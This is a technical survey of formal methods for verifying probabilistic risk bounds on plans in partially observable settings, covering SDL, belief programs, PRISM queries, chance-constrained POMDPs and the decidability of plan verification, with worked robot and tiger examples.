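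In an early version of SLAOP, SDL's predecessor, Rens and his colleagues used tableau rules for both logic and arithmetic. One rule adds the probabilities of two effects that can't occur together, and another infers that if an effect has probability $q$, its opposite has probability $1-q$. It's hard to be sure that a list of such rules covers all valid arithmetic, and they could only conjecture that theirs did. For the later version of SLAOP, they turned the open branches into systems of equations instead, and SDL extends this approach to inequalities.

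### Turning a case into inequalities

Let $b_e(k)$ be the probability of world $k$ at activity point $e$. The unknowns in a system are these beliefs, the transition probabilities $T_a(i,k)$ and the observation probabilities $O_a(k,o)$. If the query concerns utility, rewards and costs are also unknowns.

Most of the constraints are linear. The rule that a grab leaves a full can in the gripper with probability 0.8 becomes $T_{\mathit{grab}}(i,k)=0.8$ for each world $i$ in which the robot isn't holding the can, where $k$ is the world "full, held". A bound on the belief in *holding* becomes a bound on the sum of $b_e(k)$ over the two worlds in which the robot holds the can.

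The belief update is not linear. Multiplying Bayes' rule by its denominator gives

$$b_{e+1}(k)\,\sum_{j} O_a(j,o)\sum_{i} T_a(i,j)\,b_e(i)\;=\;O_a(k,o)\sum_{i} T_a(i,k)\,b_e(i).$$

If nothing in this equation is known, each term on the left is a product of four unknowns, so the equation has degree four. Linear programming can solve very large systems, but it doesn't allow products of unknowns.

How much this matters depends on where the gaps in the model are. If only the initial belief is unknown, every later belief is a ratio of two linear functions of it, however many steps the history has. Multiplying by the denominator turns a bound on belief into a linear inequality, so linear programming is enough. An unknown sensor is harder because the unknown probabilities in SDL stay the same throughout a run. If the robot weighs the can and gets a medium reading twice, the probability of that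 reading appears squared, and after ten such readings it appears to the tenth power.

To make an action's transition probabilities sum to 1 or 0, Rens and colleagues use the ceiling function, which rounds up to the nearest integer:

$$\sum_k T_a(i,k)=\Bigl\lceil \sum_k T_a(i,k) \Bigr\rceil.$$

This equation only makes the sum an integer. The paper requires the variables to be non-negative but states no upper limit, so the sum could be 2. An implementation also needs to cap it at 1. For the sensor, the paper averages the probability of reaching a world over all the starting worlds, and sets the sum of the observation probabilities in that world equal to the ceiling of this average. If the transition sums are capped, that sum is 0 when the action can't reach the world and 1 when it can.

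The paper also adds these equations only for worlds that some law covers, although every world needs them. Neither omission can create a false certificate, because a missing constraint only adds completions. The paper presents the procedure as a sketch and refers to chapter 8 of Rens's doctoral thesis (2014) for the details, so the full version may well include the missing constraints.

The framework that Rens and colleagues recommend for writing descriptions treats an action as impossible in any world that none of its effect rules covers. If an engineer forgets a case, the action is therefore impossible there, and the belief update will discard that case. To leave the effects open, the engineer has to write a law stating that the action is possible in that world without specifying what it does.

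Utility queries produce larger systems because the procedure creates a new activity point for every observation that could follow each action except the last. With four observations and six actions, this adds 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 points, each with its own belief state. The sensor does not affect the utility of a fixed sequence, so five beliefs would be enough, one before each action after the first.

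### A sensor with missing entries

The paper's second query applies the procedure to a sensor that is only partly specified. The initial belief is now complete, with probability 0.35 for "full, held", 0.35 for "full, not held", 0.2 for "empty, held" and 0.1 for "empty, not held". But for a full can in the gripper, the description specifies only a probability of 0.7 for a heavy reading and at least 0.2 for a medium reading. The query is again whether the belief in *holding* is above 0.85 after a grab and a medium reading.

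Let $m$ be the unknown probability of a medium reading for a full, held can. A heavy reading has probability 0.7, so $m$ is between 0.2 and 0.3. Any remaining probability could go to a light reading or to *Nil*, which weighing shouldn't produce but the weakened rule no longer excludes. Where the remainder goes doesn't affect the query.

With the corrected *Nil* rule, the robot can grab the can and observe *Nil* with probability 0.45, the initial probability that its gripper is free. The "no grab" case therefore has no solution. After the grab, the three possible worlds have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, as before. A medium reading then has probability

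$$0.8m + 0.1\times 0.3 + 0.1\times\tfrac13 \approx 0.8m+0.0633,$$

which is always above zero, so the "no medium reading" case has no solution either. For the bound to fail, $m$ would have to satisfy

$$\frac{0.8m+0.03}{0.8m+0.0633}\le 0.85.$$

Multiplying out gives $0.12m \le 0.0238$, so $m$ would have to be at most about 0.1986, but the description requires $m$ to be at least 0.2. None of the three cases has a solution, so the query follows.

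The belief rises with $m$, so the worst completion has $m=0.2$. The belief there is 57/67, about 0.851, compared with about 0.890 at $m=0.3$. The proof holds by a narrow margin, since the query would fail if the description gave a minimum of 0.19 for the medium reading instead of 0.2.

Without a minimum, $m$ can be as low as 0, and the belief falls to 0.03/0.0633 = 9/19, about 0.474. This solution describes a sensor that reads a full, held can as heavy 70% of the time, light 30% of the time and never medium. A failed proof can therefore give the engineer a concrete environment in which the plan breaks its bound, and the inequality for $m$ shows which quantity to measure and how precisely.

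The same procedure can check a description for contradictions, such as the one that the printed *Nil* rule causes. The engineer runs both phases on the description without the query. If no case has a solution, the description is inconsistent.

### Why the procedure always stops

The tableau phase ends because a sentence has only finitely many operators to unpack, and SDL's quantifiers range over finite lists of actions and observations. The inequality phase can always end because the logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers such as "there is an $x$".

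Tarski's method is quantifier elimination, which removes an unknown and leaves an equivalent condition on whatever remains. For example, $x^2+bx+c=0$ has a real solution exactly when $b^2\ge 4c$. In the sensor query, "some $m$ between 0.2 and 0.3 is at most 0.1986" reduces to $0.2\le 0.1986$, which is false. An engineer can also leave the threshold in the query as a variable $p$. Eliminating the other variables then gives $p<57/67$, so a single calculation finds the strongest bound that the description supports.

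Tarski's theorem does not cover the ceiling function, and adding the integers to his language would make it undecidable. SDL avoids this problem because these sums can only be 0 or 1. For a transition sum $s$, the polynomial equation $s^2=s$ can replace the ceiling and also makes the separate cap at 1 unnecessary. The sensor equation splits into two cases, depending on whether the action can reach the world. SDL formally allows any real number as a constant, but an algorithm needs constants that it can compare exactly. Fractions and finite decimals, which engineers would use in practice, meet this requirement.

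These steps give an argument for decidability that doesn't depend on the proof in Rens's thesis. Every query involves finitely many worlds and finitely many updates, so it reduces to a finite set of polynomial conditions. Tarski's algorithm decides whether these conditions have a solution.

Tarski's own algorithm is far too slow to use. In the 1970s, George Collins developed a more practical one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides the space of possible values into finitely many cells, chosen so that no polynomial in the system changes sign within a cell, so testing one point from each cell is enough. In the sensor query, the relevant values of $m$ are about 0.1986, 0.2 and 0.3. They divide the line into seven cells, the three points and the four intervals around them, and no cell satisfies all the constraints. This is trivial with one unknown, but the number of cells can grow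 doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns.

Entailment in SDL is a claim about all completions, so its negation claims only that some completion violates the queried statement. Such claims belong to the existential theory of the reals, which is easier to decide than the full theory covered by Tarski's theorem. John Canny showed in 1988 that an algorithm can decide them using memory polynomial in the size of the system. The problem is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies an arbitrary propositional formula. The best general algorithms take time exponential in the number of unknowns.

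### How large the systems become

A model with $n$ fluents has $2^n$ worlds, so each action has $4^n$ unknown transition probabilities, one for every ordered pair of worlds. The table assumes four possible observations.

| Fluents | Worlds | Transition unknowns per action | Sensor unknowns per action | Belief unknowns per activity point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 32 |
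| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 4.2 million | 1,048,576 |

The number of unknowns overstates the difficulty when the description is nearly complete. The sensor query has three actions and three activity points, so its systems start with 48 transition unknowns, 48 sensor unknowns and 12 belief unknowns. The laws fix almost all of these, and only $m$ affects the answer. A million known transition probabilities would take up memory, but a computer could process them quickly.

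However, an interval requires more computation than it appears to. With ten fluents, the law that the tiger's position is audible with probability at least 0.80 when it is on the left covers 512 worlds, each with its own unknown accuracy. The engineer may have a single accuracy in mind but can't state that in SDL, so the procedure has to treat the 512 accuracies as independent. If SDL allowed named parameters, there would be only one unknown.

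Rens and colleagues did not work out the complexity of their procedure and named it as their next task. Canny's result gives a rough upper limit of exponential memory, because the polynomial systems are exponentially large in the length of the description and query. The lower limit is far below this. Even for queries with no actions, SDL entailment is at least as hard as recognizing propositional contradictions, because an empty description entails $B\varphi=0$ exactly when $\varphi$ is a contradiction.

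In 2017, Rens, Meyer and Moodley wrote in *A Stochastic Belief Management Architecture for Agent Control* that, to their knowledge, nobody had implemented the procedure or analyzed its efficiency. No implementation or complexity result appears to have been published since then. Their agent design uses SDL to answer queries but not to plan. The planner needs a complete POMDP, so the agent fills each gap with the most evenly spread probabilities that the description allows. For the sensor without a minimum for medium readings, this would set $m$ to 0.1 and give a belief in *holding* of about 0.77. Using one completion takes much less computation, but it would miss the sensor that gives 0.474.

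SDL has no implementation, so the best guide to what it could handle is the performance of general-purpose solvers. Z3 and cvc5, two widely used programs for checking logical and arithmetic constraints, can decide polynomial systems exactly. As a rule of thumb, they can handle hundreds of unknowns if most of the constraints are linear and few unknowns multiply one another, but they can fail on a dozen unknowns that all multiply one another. Descriptions with a few fluents and a few uncertain numbers should therefore be solvable. A description with ten fluents and intervals throughout would almost certainly not be, unless an engineer first simplified it by hand.

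Approximate solvers can go further, but only some of their answers count as proofs. A numerical search refutes the query if it finds a completion in which the bound fails, since anyone can check that completion by direct calculation. If the search finds none, it may have missed one. The solver dReal avoids this problem by allowing a small tolerance in each constraint. Its report that a system has no solution is a proof, but a possible solution it reports may exist only because of the tolerance. In the sensor query, $m=0.2$ violates the inequality $0.12m\le 0.0238$ by only about 0.0002, so a tolerance of 0.001 would be enough for dReal to report a possible solution and miss a valid certificate.

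## Which languages can ask about loops and events over time?

SDL can't describe a plan such as "keep listening until you're sure", because each SDL sentence covers a fixed number of actions. Several other languages allow loops, queries about whether an event ever happens, or both, but they allow fewer kinds of gap in the model, and "risk" means something different in each.

### Belief programs

In 2015, Vaishak Belle and Hector Levesque introduced *belief programs*, which extend Golog, a robot programming language that builds on the situation calculus. A Golog program combines actions with tests, loops and points where the robot may choose freely between actions. In a belief program, actions and sensors can be unreliable. Every test is a condition on the robot's degrees of belief, since the robot can't observe the state directly.

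Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, developed a formal semantics for these programs and a language for queries about them. In their example, a robot on a line is looking for coffee at position 2. When it tries to move one unit east, it succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is. Its sensor reports whether there is coffee at its current position. The robot runs this program:

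```
while B(position = 2) < 1 do
    while Conf(position, 0.5) <= 0.5 do
        sense
    end while
    move east
end while
```

*Conf* is the probability the robot assigns to being within 0.5 of its average estimated position. The robot reads its sensor until *Conf* exceeds 50%, then moves, and repeats both steps until it is certain that it has reached the coffee.

At the start, the robot believes it is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The average is 0.5 and both positions are within 0.5 of it, so the robot is confident enough to move. After moving, it gives probability 1/4 to position 0, 1/2 to position 1 and 1/4 to position 2. Only position 1 is close enough to the average, so the robot's confidence falls to 50% and it reads the sensor. The robot assumes the sensor is perfect, so a positive reading makes it certain that it is at 2, while a negative reading rules out 2 and leaves probabilities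 of 1/3 for position 0 and 2/3 for position 1.

Queries use a variant of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a standard language for properties of Markov models. The operator $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually", $\mathbf{F}^{\le k}$ means "within $k$ steps", and $\mathbf{P}$ puts a bound on a probability. Liu and Lakemeyer ask two questions about the robot:

$$\mathbf{P}_{>0.05}\bigl[\mathbf{F}^{\le 2}\,B(\mathit{position}=2)=1\bigr] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{P}_{=1}\bigl[\mathbf{F}\,B(\mathit{position}=2)=1\bigr].$$

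The formula on the left means that the robot has a probability above 0.05 of becoming certain within two steps that it has arrived. The one on the right means that the robot is almost sure to become certain eventually. A step is a move or a reading, and tests take no steps.

The program above leaves the robot no choices, so it is a single plan. *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) uses a version of the example in which the robot may either move or sense on each pass through the loop. A bound must then hold for every way of making this choice based only on the robot's beliefs, so one proof covers a family of plans.

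### Separate models for the world and the robot

In SDL, a single structure determines both the true probabilities and the agent's beliefs. Liu and Lakemeyer use two *action theories*, each of which describes the effects of actions and the probability of each outcome. One is true of the world, and the robot uses the other to update its beliefs. In the coffee example, the theories differ in how they describe the sensor. The real sensor detects the coffee with probability 0.8 and gives a false positive with probability 0.1 when the robot is one unit away.

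In a query, $\mathbf{P}$ refers to the true theory and $B$ to the robot's theory, so one can ask how often a robot with a faulty model will reach a particular belief. But the events inside $\mathbf{P}$ have to be conditions on beliefs, so the language can express the robot becoming certain that it has arrived but not the arrival itself.

This suits a risk bound with two thresholds, like the one that Zhitnikov and Indelman proposed. For example,

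$$\mathbf{P}_{\le \epsilon}\bigl[\mathbf{F}^{\le k}\,B(\mathit{harm})>\delta\bigr]$$

limits how often the robot's belief in harm rises above $\delta$ within $k$ steps. To bound the probability of harm itself, an engineer would have to make the harm visible, for instance by ending the program with a perfect check for it that both theories describe correctly. The robot's belief in harm then becomes 1 exactly when harm has occurred, as long as the robot hadn't already ruled it out.

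The description can leave the world's initial state open. In the example, it states only that the robot's true position is 0 or less, which allows infinitely many starting positions and gives no probabilities for them. Almost everything else must be exact. Each action needs finitely many outcomes with stated probabilities, and the robot's initial belief must be a specific distribution over finitely many values. The description therefore can't state only that a sensor's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.90, which SDL can express with two inequalities. It can include a finite list of candidate sensors if the sensor's type is part of the state. The robot then needs an initial belief about the type, but the description can leave the true type open.

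### What an algorithm can't verify

Liu and Lakemeyer's main results are negative. They kept the underlying arithmetic simple enough for Tarski's algorithm and varied how the action theory could describe actions. An effect or a probability is *context-free* if it doesn't depend on the current state. A *local effect* may depend on the state, but any new value must be one of the action's arguments. The effect of the coffee robot's move is not local, because the new position is the sum of the old position and the distance moved.

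| Outcome probabilities | Effects of actions | Is verification decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Context-free | No |
| Context-free | Local | No |
| Context-free | Context-free | Open |

The probability of a sensor reading depends on the state, so context-free probabilities rule out sensors. The second row therefore shows that verification can be undecidable even for a robot that never observes anything.

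The proof for the first row uses *probabilistic automata*, finite-state machines that change state at random as they read a word. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some word brings it to an accepting state with probability at least $\xi$. Liu and Lakemeyer turn each letter into an action. Their program chooses actions freely and stops once the robot's belief that the automaton is in an accepting state reaches $\xi$. The robot has no sensor, so its belief always matches the probabilities of the automaton's states. An algorithm that could verify every such program could therefore also decide whether such a word exists, so verification is undecidable.

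(The formula printed in the proof puts the probability of stopping above zero. By the paper's own definition, this would have to hold for every choice of letters, whereas the problem asks whether there is at least one suitable word. The proof works if the formula instead puts the probability at exactly zero, because that is true when no such word exists.)

For the second row, the proof moves the dependence on the state from the action's probability to its effect. The action always tosses a fair coin, but the result changes the state only if the automaton is in the right state. This is enough because the problem about words stays undecidable even for automata with a single random transition.

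These results rule out an algorithm that works for every program, but a particular program may still be easy to analyze. For example, the query about eventual certainty is false for the coffee robot. The robot moves again after each negative reading, so it can pass the coffee without a positive reading, and from then on every reading is negative. When the robot starts at position 0, this happens in about 7% of runs, and in those runs it never stops.

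### The decidable case

The problem becomes decidable if the query has a fixed time limit, meaning that it is either a condition on the initial belief or a single $\mathbf{P}$ applied to conditions on beliefs, using only "at the next step" or "until, within $k$ steps". Effects and probabilities can depend on the state in any way, as long as the description uses exact numbers and finitely many outcomes.

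Even with a time limit, there may be infinitely many starting states, so Liu and Lakemeyer group them. Two starting states belong to the same group if the same relevant conditions hold after every sequence of at most $k$ actions. The relevant conditions are those that appear in the description of the start, the outcome probabilities, the program's tests and the query. There are finitely many of these conditions, so there are finitely many groups. Each group produces one finite POMDP, which existing tools such as PRISM and Storm can check.

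In the coffee example, $k$ is 2 and there are four possible events (the robot moves or fails to move, and the reading is positive or negative), so there are 21 sequences of length at most 2. The starting positions form three groups: 0, −1, and all other negative positions. Position −1 needs its own group because two successful moves would take the robot to 1, where false positives are possible, even though the program never makes two moves in a row.

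From position 0, the robot becomes certain within two steps with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, although it is really still at position 1. From any other starting position, the probability is zero. The paper gives the bound as "at least 0.05" in one place and "more than 0.05" in another, but the query fails either way because it must hold for every starting position.

The number of sequences grows exponentially with $k$, and each relevant condition can be true or false after each sequence. So the number of groups could grow doubly exponentially in the worst case.

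### Abstracting belief programs

*Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents the first general verification algorithm. It builds a single abstract POMDP instead of one for each group of starting states. Each abstract state combines a logical formula, such as "the position is at most 0", with the part of the program still to be run. The algorithm finds the highest probability of reaching a target belief in zero steps, then in one, then in two, and so on, and gives the result as a list of cases instead of one number.

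In their version of the coffee example, a move covers one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2, and the sensor is perfect. The robot is certain that it starts at 0, but the description again says only that its true position is 0 or less. The algorithm checks whether the probability that the robot ever becomes certain of its arrival can exceed 0.1. After two steps it finds a probability of 0.2 for a start at 0 and zero for any start further west, so the bound of 0.1 fails. In this framework, the robot knows the true action theory, so it can be wrong about where it starts but not about how its sensor works.

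The algorithm can disprove an upper bound but never confirm one. If it reaches its step limit without finding a violation, it returns "unknown", since a violation might still appear later. The bound does hold for every step count checked, which would be enough for a plan with a short horizon. However, the prototype can handle only very short horizons. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, both versions of the prototype ran out of memory at five steps in the coffee example. At four steps, the version designed to save memory took about five and a half minutes and the simpler one half a second.

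A different kind of abstraction removes the noise from the program. In an example from *Using Abstraction for Interpretable Robot Programs in Stochastic Domains* (2022), a robot follows each unreliable move with a sonar reading, which is correct with probability 0.8 and otherwise off by one unit. An engineer writes a high-level program that has no noisy actions, along with a mapping that translates it into moves and readings. If the two levels are *bisimilar*, meaning that they match step by step, the high-level program accurately summarizes the detailed one.

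*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) adds that the high-level program can use an ordinary logic without probabilities, which makes it easier to check that events happen in the right order. But a risk bound can't be stated for a program without probabilities, so the engineer would still have to prove it for the detailed program.

### Probabilistic knowledge-based programs

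*Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2015) presents a simpler language for experts who want to write a plan by hand and then verify it automatically. Its intended uses include military operations and spacecraft, where people may not want to leave decisions to an automated planner. In Lang and Zanuttini's earlier *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2012), the agent's actions depend on what it knows. In the newer language, they can also depend on how probable it thinks something is.

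Their programs consist of actions, sequences, "if" statements and "while" loops. The tests can add and multiply probabilities and compare them with one another, whereas SDL compares each one only with a constant. Their variant of the tiger problem has five doors, with tigers behind two and a princess behind a third. When the agent listens at a door, it hears a roar half the time if a tiger is there and never otherwise. The program listens once at each of the first four doors, then keeps listening at the door least likely to hide a tiger, and opens that door once the probability of a tiger behind it is at most 0.1.

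In one run, the agent hears a roar only at door 3. The probability of a tiger behind door 1 is then 0.2. The agent listens at door 1 twice more and hears nothing, which lowers the probability to 0.11 and then 0.06, so it opens the door. The agent checks the probability against a 10% limit before opening any door, so this bound on its belief holds by construction, provided that the model is correct.

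Verification here means checking whether the program's expected total reward over a finite horizon is at least a given value. As in SDL, if the rewards count harm, this check bounds the risk before execution. Rewards can also depend on beliefs, so an engineer could penalize each step at which the agent's belief in harm is too high.

Lang and Zanuttini prove that this problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the input size. Their algorithm goes through every possible sequence of observations, computes its probability and reward, and adds their product to a running total. The number of sequences is exponential, but the algorithm only has to store one at a time. It also keeps the belief state small by storing the history of actions and observations and computing probabilities from it when a test needs them.

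Mundhenk and colleagues had earlier shown that verification is already PSPACE-hard for much simpler plans, in which the action depends only on the time. The settings differ slightly, but the comparison suggests that tests on beliefs make verification little harder. Such tests can also make plans exponentially shorter than any representation from which the agent can quickly read off its next action, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. However, evaluating a test during execution can itself be a hard computation.

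However, the model must be a complete POMDP, including the initial belief. The result also covers only finite horizons, so it can't prove that a loop will eventually end.

### Distribution temporal logic

*Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) combines two kinds of condition in one formula. A *state predicate* is true when the hidden state is in a given set, and a *belief predicate* is true when some function of the belief state is below zero. The function doesn't have to be linear, so a formula can refer to the *entropy* of the belief, a measure of how uncertain the agent is.

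In the first example, someone repeatedly flips one of three coins, which land heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The agent has to watch until the entropy of its belief is below 0.8 bits and then name the most likely coin. If all three are equally likely at the start, three tails in a row leave the entropy at about 0.94 bits. A fourth lowers it to 0.72, and the agent can then name the coin that favors tails, which has a probability of 83%. In a larger example, a rescue robot must move a survivor to another room if it is sufficiently sure that its current room contains a survivor and is unsafe.

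The 2013 paper covers *monitoring*, in which an algorithm analyzes a run after it has ended. The record contains the actions, the observations and the agent's beliefs, so it already determines whether each belief predicate is true. The algorithm first checks whether any sequence of hidden states could satisfy the formula. If so, it lists all the sequences that fit the record, computes the probability of each, and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the formula.

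Risk here is the probability that harm occurred in a particular run, given everything the agent observed. An alarm can therefore raise the probability that the robot was in a hazard several steps earlier. The formulas can express that something eventually happens but not that something always holds, so the probability that a run was safe can be computed as 1 minus the probability that harm occurred.

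Monitoring requires a complete POMDP and gives no guarantee about future runs, so it can't produce a certificate. Jones and colleagues left verifying whole models to later work.

### PRISM queries and chance constraints

PRISM, the model checker that Kwiatkowska and her colleagues develop, accepts POMDPs in which the modeler declares what the agent can observe. The modeler can use the query `Pmax=? [ F "crash" ]` to request the highest probability of ever reaching a crash, over all strategies that depend only on the agent's observations. If this probability is at most 5%, every plan meets the 5% bound. The exact probability is not computable in general when the horizon is unlimited, so PRISM gives a lower and an upper bound on it.

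The target has to be observable, so the agent must always be able to tell from its observation whether it has reached the target. PRISM computes with belief states, and this condition ensures that the states in each belief are either all in the target or all outside it. A crash normally meets the condition because the agent notices it, but a contaminated room may not, because a robot may enter it without knowing.

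An engineer can deal with hidden harm in two ways. To check only one finite-state controller, the engineer can combine it with the POMDP. This gives a Markov chain, which has no choices, so it no longer matters what the agent can observe. To cover all strategies over a fixed horizon, the engineer can add a final step that reveals whether harm has occurred, since this information comes too late to affect any decision.

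Chance-constrained POMDPs, the formulation that Santana, Thiébaux and Williams use, allow hidden harm directly. The modeler lists the states to avoid, and the planner maximizes reward among the conditional trees within the limit on execution risk. Let $r(b)$ be the probability that belief $b$ gives to the forbidden states. The execution risk from $b$ is

$$er(b) = r(b) + \bigl(1-r(b)\bigr)\sum_{o}\Pr\nolimits_{\mathrm{safe}}(o)\;er(b_o),$$

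where $\Pr_{\mathrm{safe}}(o)$ is the probability of the next observation if the agent is safe now, and $b_o$ is the belief after that observation, under the same assumption. For the tiger controller's first two doors, this gives 0.030 + 0.970 × 0.030, or about 5.9%.

The formula counts harm whether or not the agent notices it, but such a constraint can only require the agent to avoid certain states. To express a rule about order, such as "don't enter the corridor before charging the battery", the modeler has to add a record of past events to the state.

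| Language | What it can analyze | What the bound limits | What the description can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | Fixed action sequences and single histories | Belief after a history, or expected reward | Any probability, reward or initial belief |
| Belief programs | Programs with loops and free choices | How often the robot reaches a certain belief | The true starting state |
| Probabilistic knowledge-based programs | Programs with loops, over a finite horizon | Expected reward, which can encode harm | Nothing |
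| Distribution temporal logic (2013) | One recorded run | Probability that harm occurred, given the record | Nothing |
| PRISM queries for POMDPs | All strategies | Probability of reaching an observable target | Nothing |
| Chance-constrained POMDPs | Conditional trees over a finite horizon | Probability of harm during the run | Nothing |

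## Which plan-verification problems are decidable?

An algorithm can always compute the risk of a given plan in a complete POMDP if the plan is a tree or a finite-state controller. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists is harder, and is undecidable when the plan's memory has no limit.

| Type of plan | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether a good enough plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with a fixed horizon | Decidable | Decidable |
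| Finite-state controller with a fixed number of memory states | Decidable in polynomial time | Decidable |
| Finite-state controller of any size | Decidable in polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Plan with unlimited memory | Depends on the language of the plan (undecidable for belief programs in general) | Undecidable |

Memory matters because the agent can't see the state. If it could, Kwiatkowska and colleagues note, it could reach a target with the highest possible probability by following a plan that depends only on the current state and never randomizes. There are finitely many such plans, so an algorithm can compare them all. In a POMDP, the best action may depend on everything the agent has done and observed, and there is no limit on the number of possible histories.

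### Why no algorithm can search every plan

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. As with belief programs, the proof relies on probabilistic automata, which change state at random as they read a word. Such an automaton is a POMDP with only one observation, so a plan is a word, and its probability of success is the probability that the automaton accepts that word.

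Whether such a word exists is undecidable because a small automaton can compare two strings of any length. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs from the literature. One well-known proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with tiles that each have one string on top and another below. The task is to lay tiles in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. For example, if tile A has 1 over 11 and tile B has 101 over 01, then A followed by B gives 1101 in both rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

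To turn this into a planning problem, let each action lay a tile. The machine reads the digits in the top row and tosses a fair coin for each one. On heads it settles on that digit for good, and on tails it moves to the next. It settles on the first digit with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The probability $x$ that it settles on a 1 is therefore the top row read as a binary fraction. For example, the row 1101 gives $x$ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Let $y$ be the same probability for the bottom row. If every string on a tile ends in 1, then $x=y$ exactly when the rows match.

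The machine begins with another coin toss to choose a row. If it chooses the top row, it accepts if it settles on a 1, and if it chooses the bottom row, it accepts if it doesn't. The probability of acceptance is

$$p=\tfrac12 x+\tfrac12(1-y)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(x-y),$$

which is 1/2 exactly when the rows match. Now run two independent copies of the machine and count the plan as successful if one particular copy accepts and the other doesn't. The probability of success is $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 when $p=1/2$ and lower otherwise. Tile A followed by tile B gives 1/4, while tile A alone gives 15/64, about 0.234. A plan that lays at least one tile therefore succeeds with probability 1/4 exactly when it solves the puzzle. To require a probability above the threshold instead of equal to it, one can add a tiny chance of success that shrinks with each tile, fast enough to stay smaller than the shortfall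 from any mismatch.

Checking a row of tiles is easy, so an algorithm that tries longer and longer rows will find a solution if one exists. If none exists, it will search forever. Rote shows that the problem is undecidable even for one particular automaton with 11 states, where the only input is the starting distribution. So even when the model is fixed and fully known, no algorithm can decide the problem for every initial belief.

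When the aim is to reach a goal, the problem remains undecidable even if an approximate answer is enough. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009), Richard Lipton recounts how he and Anne Condon showed that probabilistic automata can in effect perform any computation. The input word supplies a supposed record of the computation, and the automaton uses random choices to check whether its consecutive steps agree. Therefore, no algorithm can distinguish POMDPs in which some plan succeeds at least 99% of the time from those in which every plan succeeds at most 1% of the time.

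### What this means for risk

These results apply to the claim that every plan keeps the risk of a crash within 5%. The claim is false if some plan reaches a crash with probability above 5%, so verification treats the crash as the goal. Without a limit on the horizon, no algorithm can decide every such claim or reliably estimate the highest crash risk across all plans.

Finding one plan that avoids a crash forever with probability above 95% is also undecidable in general, since Madani and colleagues' results cover problems of avoiding certain states. However, this problem is easier in that an algorithm can find such a plan whenever one exists. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if any plan keeps the agent safe forever with probability above some threshold, a finite-state controller does too, so the algorithm can check larger and larger controllers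 until it finds one.

Roughly, this is because in a run that stays safe, the remaining risk, given the agent's observations, shrinks toward zero. After enough steps, the agent can disregard the states that have become very improbable and follow a plan that is certain to avoid harm in all the others. It then needs to remember only which of those remaining states are still possible, and there are finitely many sets of states. A finite tree is enough for the steps before that point.

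(The paper's own proof uses a lemma that a safe run almost surely reaches a belief from which the agent can avoid harm with certainty. This isn't always true. Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, and a faulty one breaks with probability 1/2 at each step. A machine that keeps running is more and more likely to be sound, but the agent never becomes certain of it. The theorem still holds, because a belief with a very small remaining risk is enough.)

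It follows that an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable risk from above and below. The risk of any controller is an upper limit, and the lowest risk that any plan could achieve over $n$ steps is a lower limit. As the algorithm checks more controllers and increases $n$, the best upper and lower limits converge to the lowest achievable risk. If this risk differs from the bound, the algorithm eventually determines whether it is above or below, although nobody can say in advance how long this will take. The problem is undecidable only because the lowest achievable risk may equal the bound exactly, in which case the algorithm may never stop.

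### Limiting the horizon

A fixed horizon allows only finitely many conditional trees. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so a three-step tree has seven nodes and there are $3^7=2{,}187$ possible trees. For ten steps there are about $10^{488}$. An algorithm doesn't have to list them all, but Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the problem is still PSPACE-complete if the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the POMDP. SDL's decidability also depends on a fixed number of actions.

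Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, find such trees with a constraint solver. In their example, a robot has to cross a kitchen and pick up a cup without hitting chairs whose positions are uncertain. Whatever the robot observes, it must eventually reach a belief in which the probability of the goal is above a threshold, such as 0.8. Until then, the probability of the unsafe states must stay below a second threshold, such as 0.2, in every belief. These are limits on belief after observation, so the probability of harm over the whole run can be higher than 0.2.

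The solver first looks for a single sequence of actions and observations that meets both conditions. This is only a candidate, because the robot can't choose what it observes. The algorithm then looks for a continuation for every other possible observation at each step. If it can't find one, it adds a constraint that rules out the failed candidate and asks the solver for another. When no candidates are left, it allows one more step, up to a limit set by the user. It stops when it has a complete plan or reports that none exists within the limit. Wang and colleagues consider a limit reasonable because robots have limited time and energy, but a failed search doesn't rule out a longer plan.

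### Limiting the plan's memory

A finite-state controller can run forever and still be easy to check. Combining the controller with a POMDP gives a Markov chain in which each state is a pair, the state of the world and the memory state of the controller. The risk from a harmful state is 1. From any other state it is the average of the risks from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives one linear equation for each pair, and an algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. (If there are several solutions, the risk is the smallest non-negative one.)

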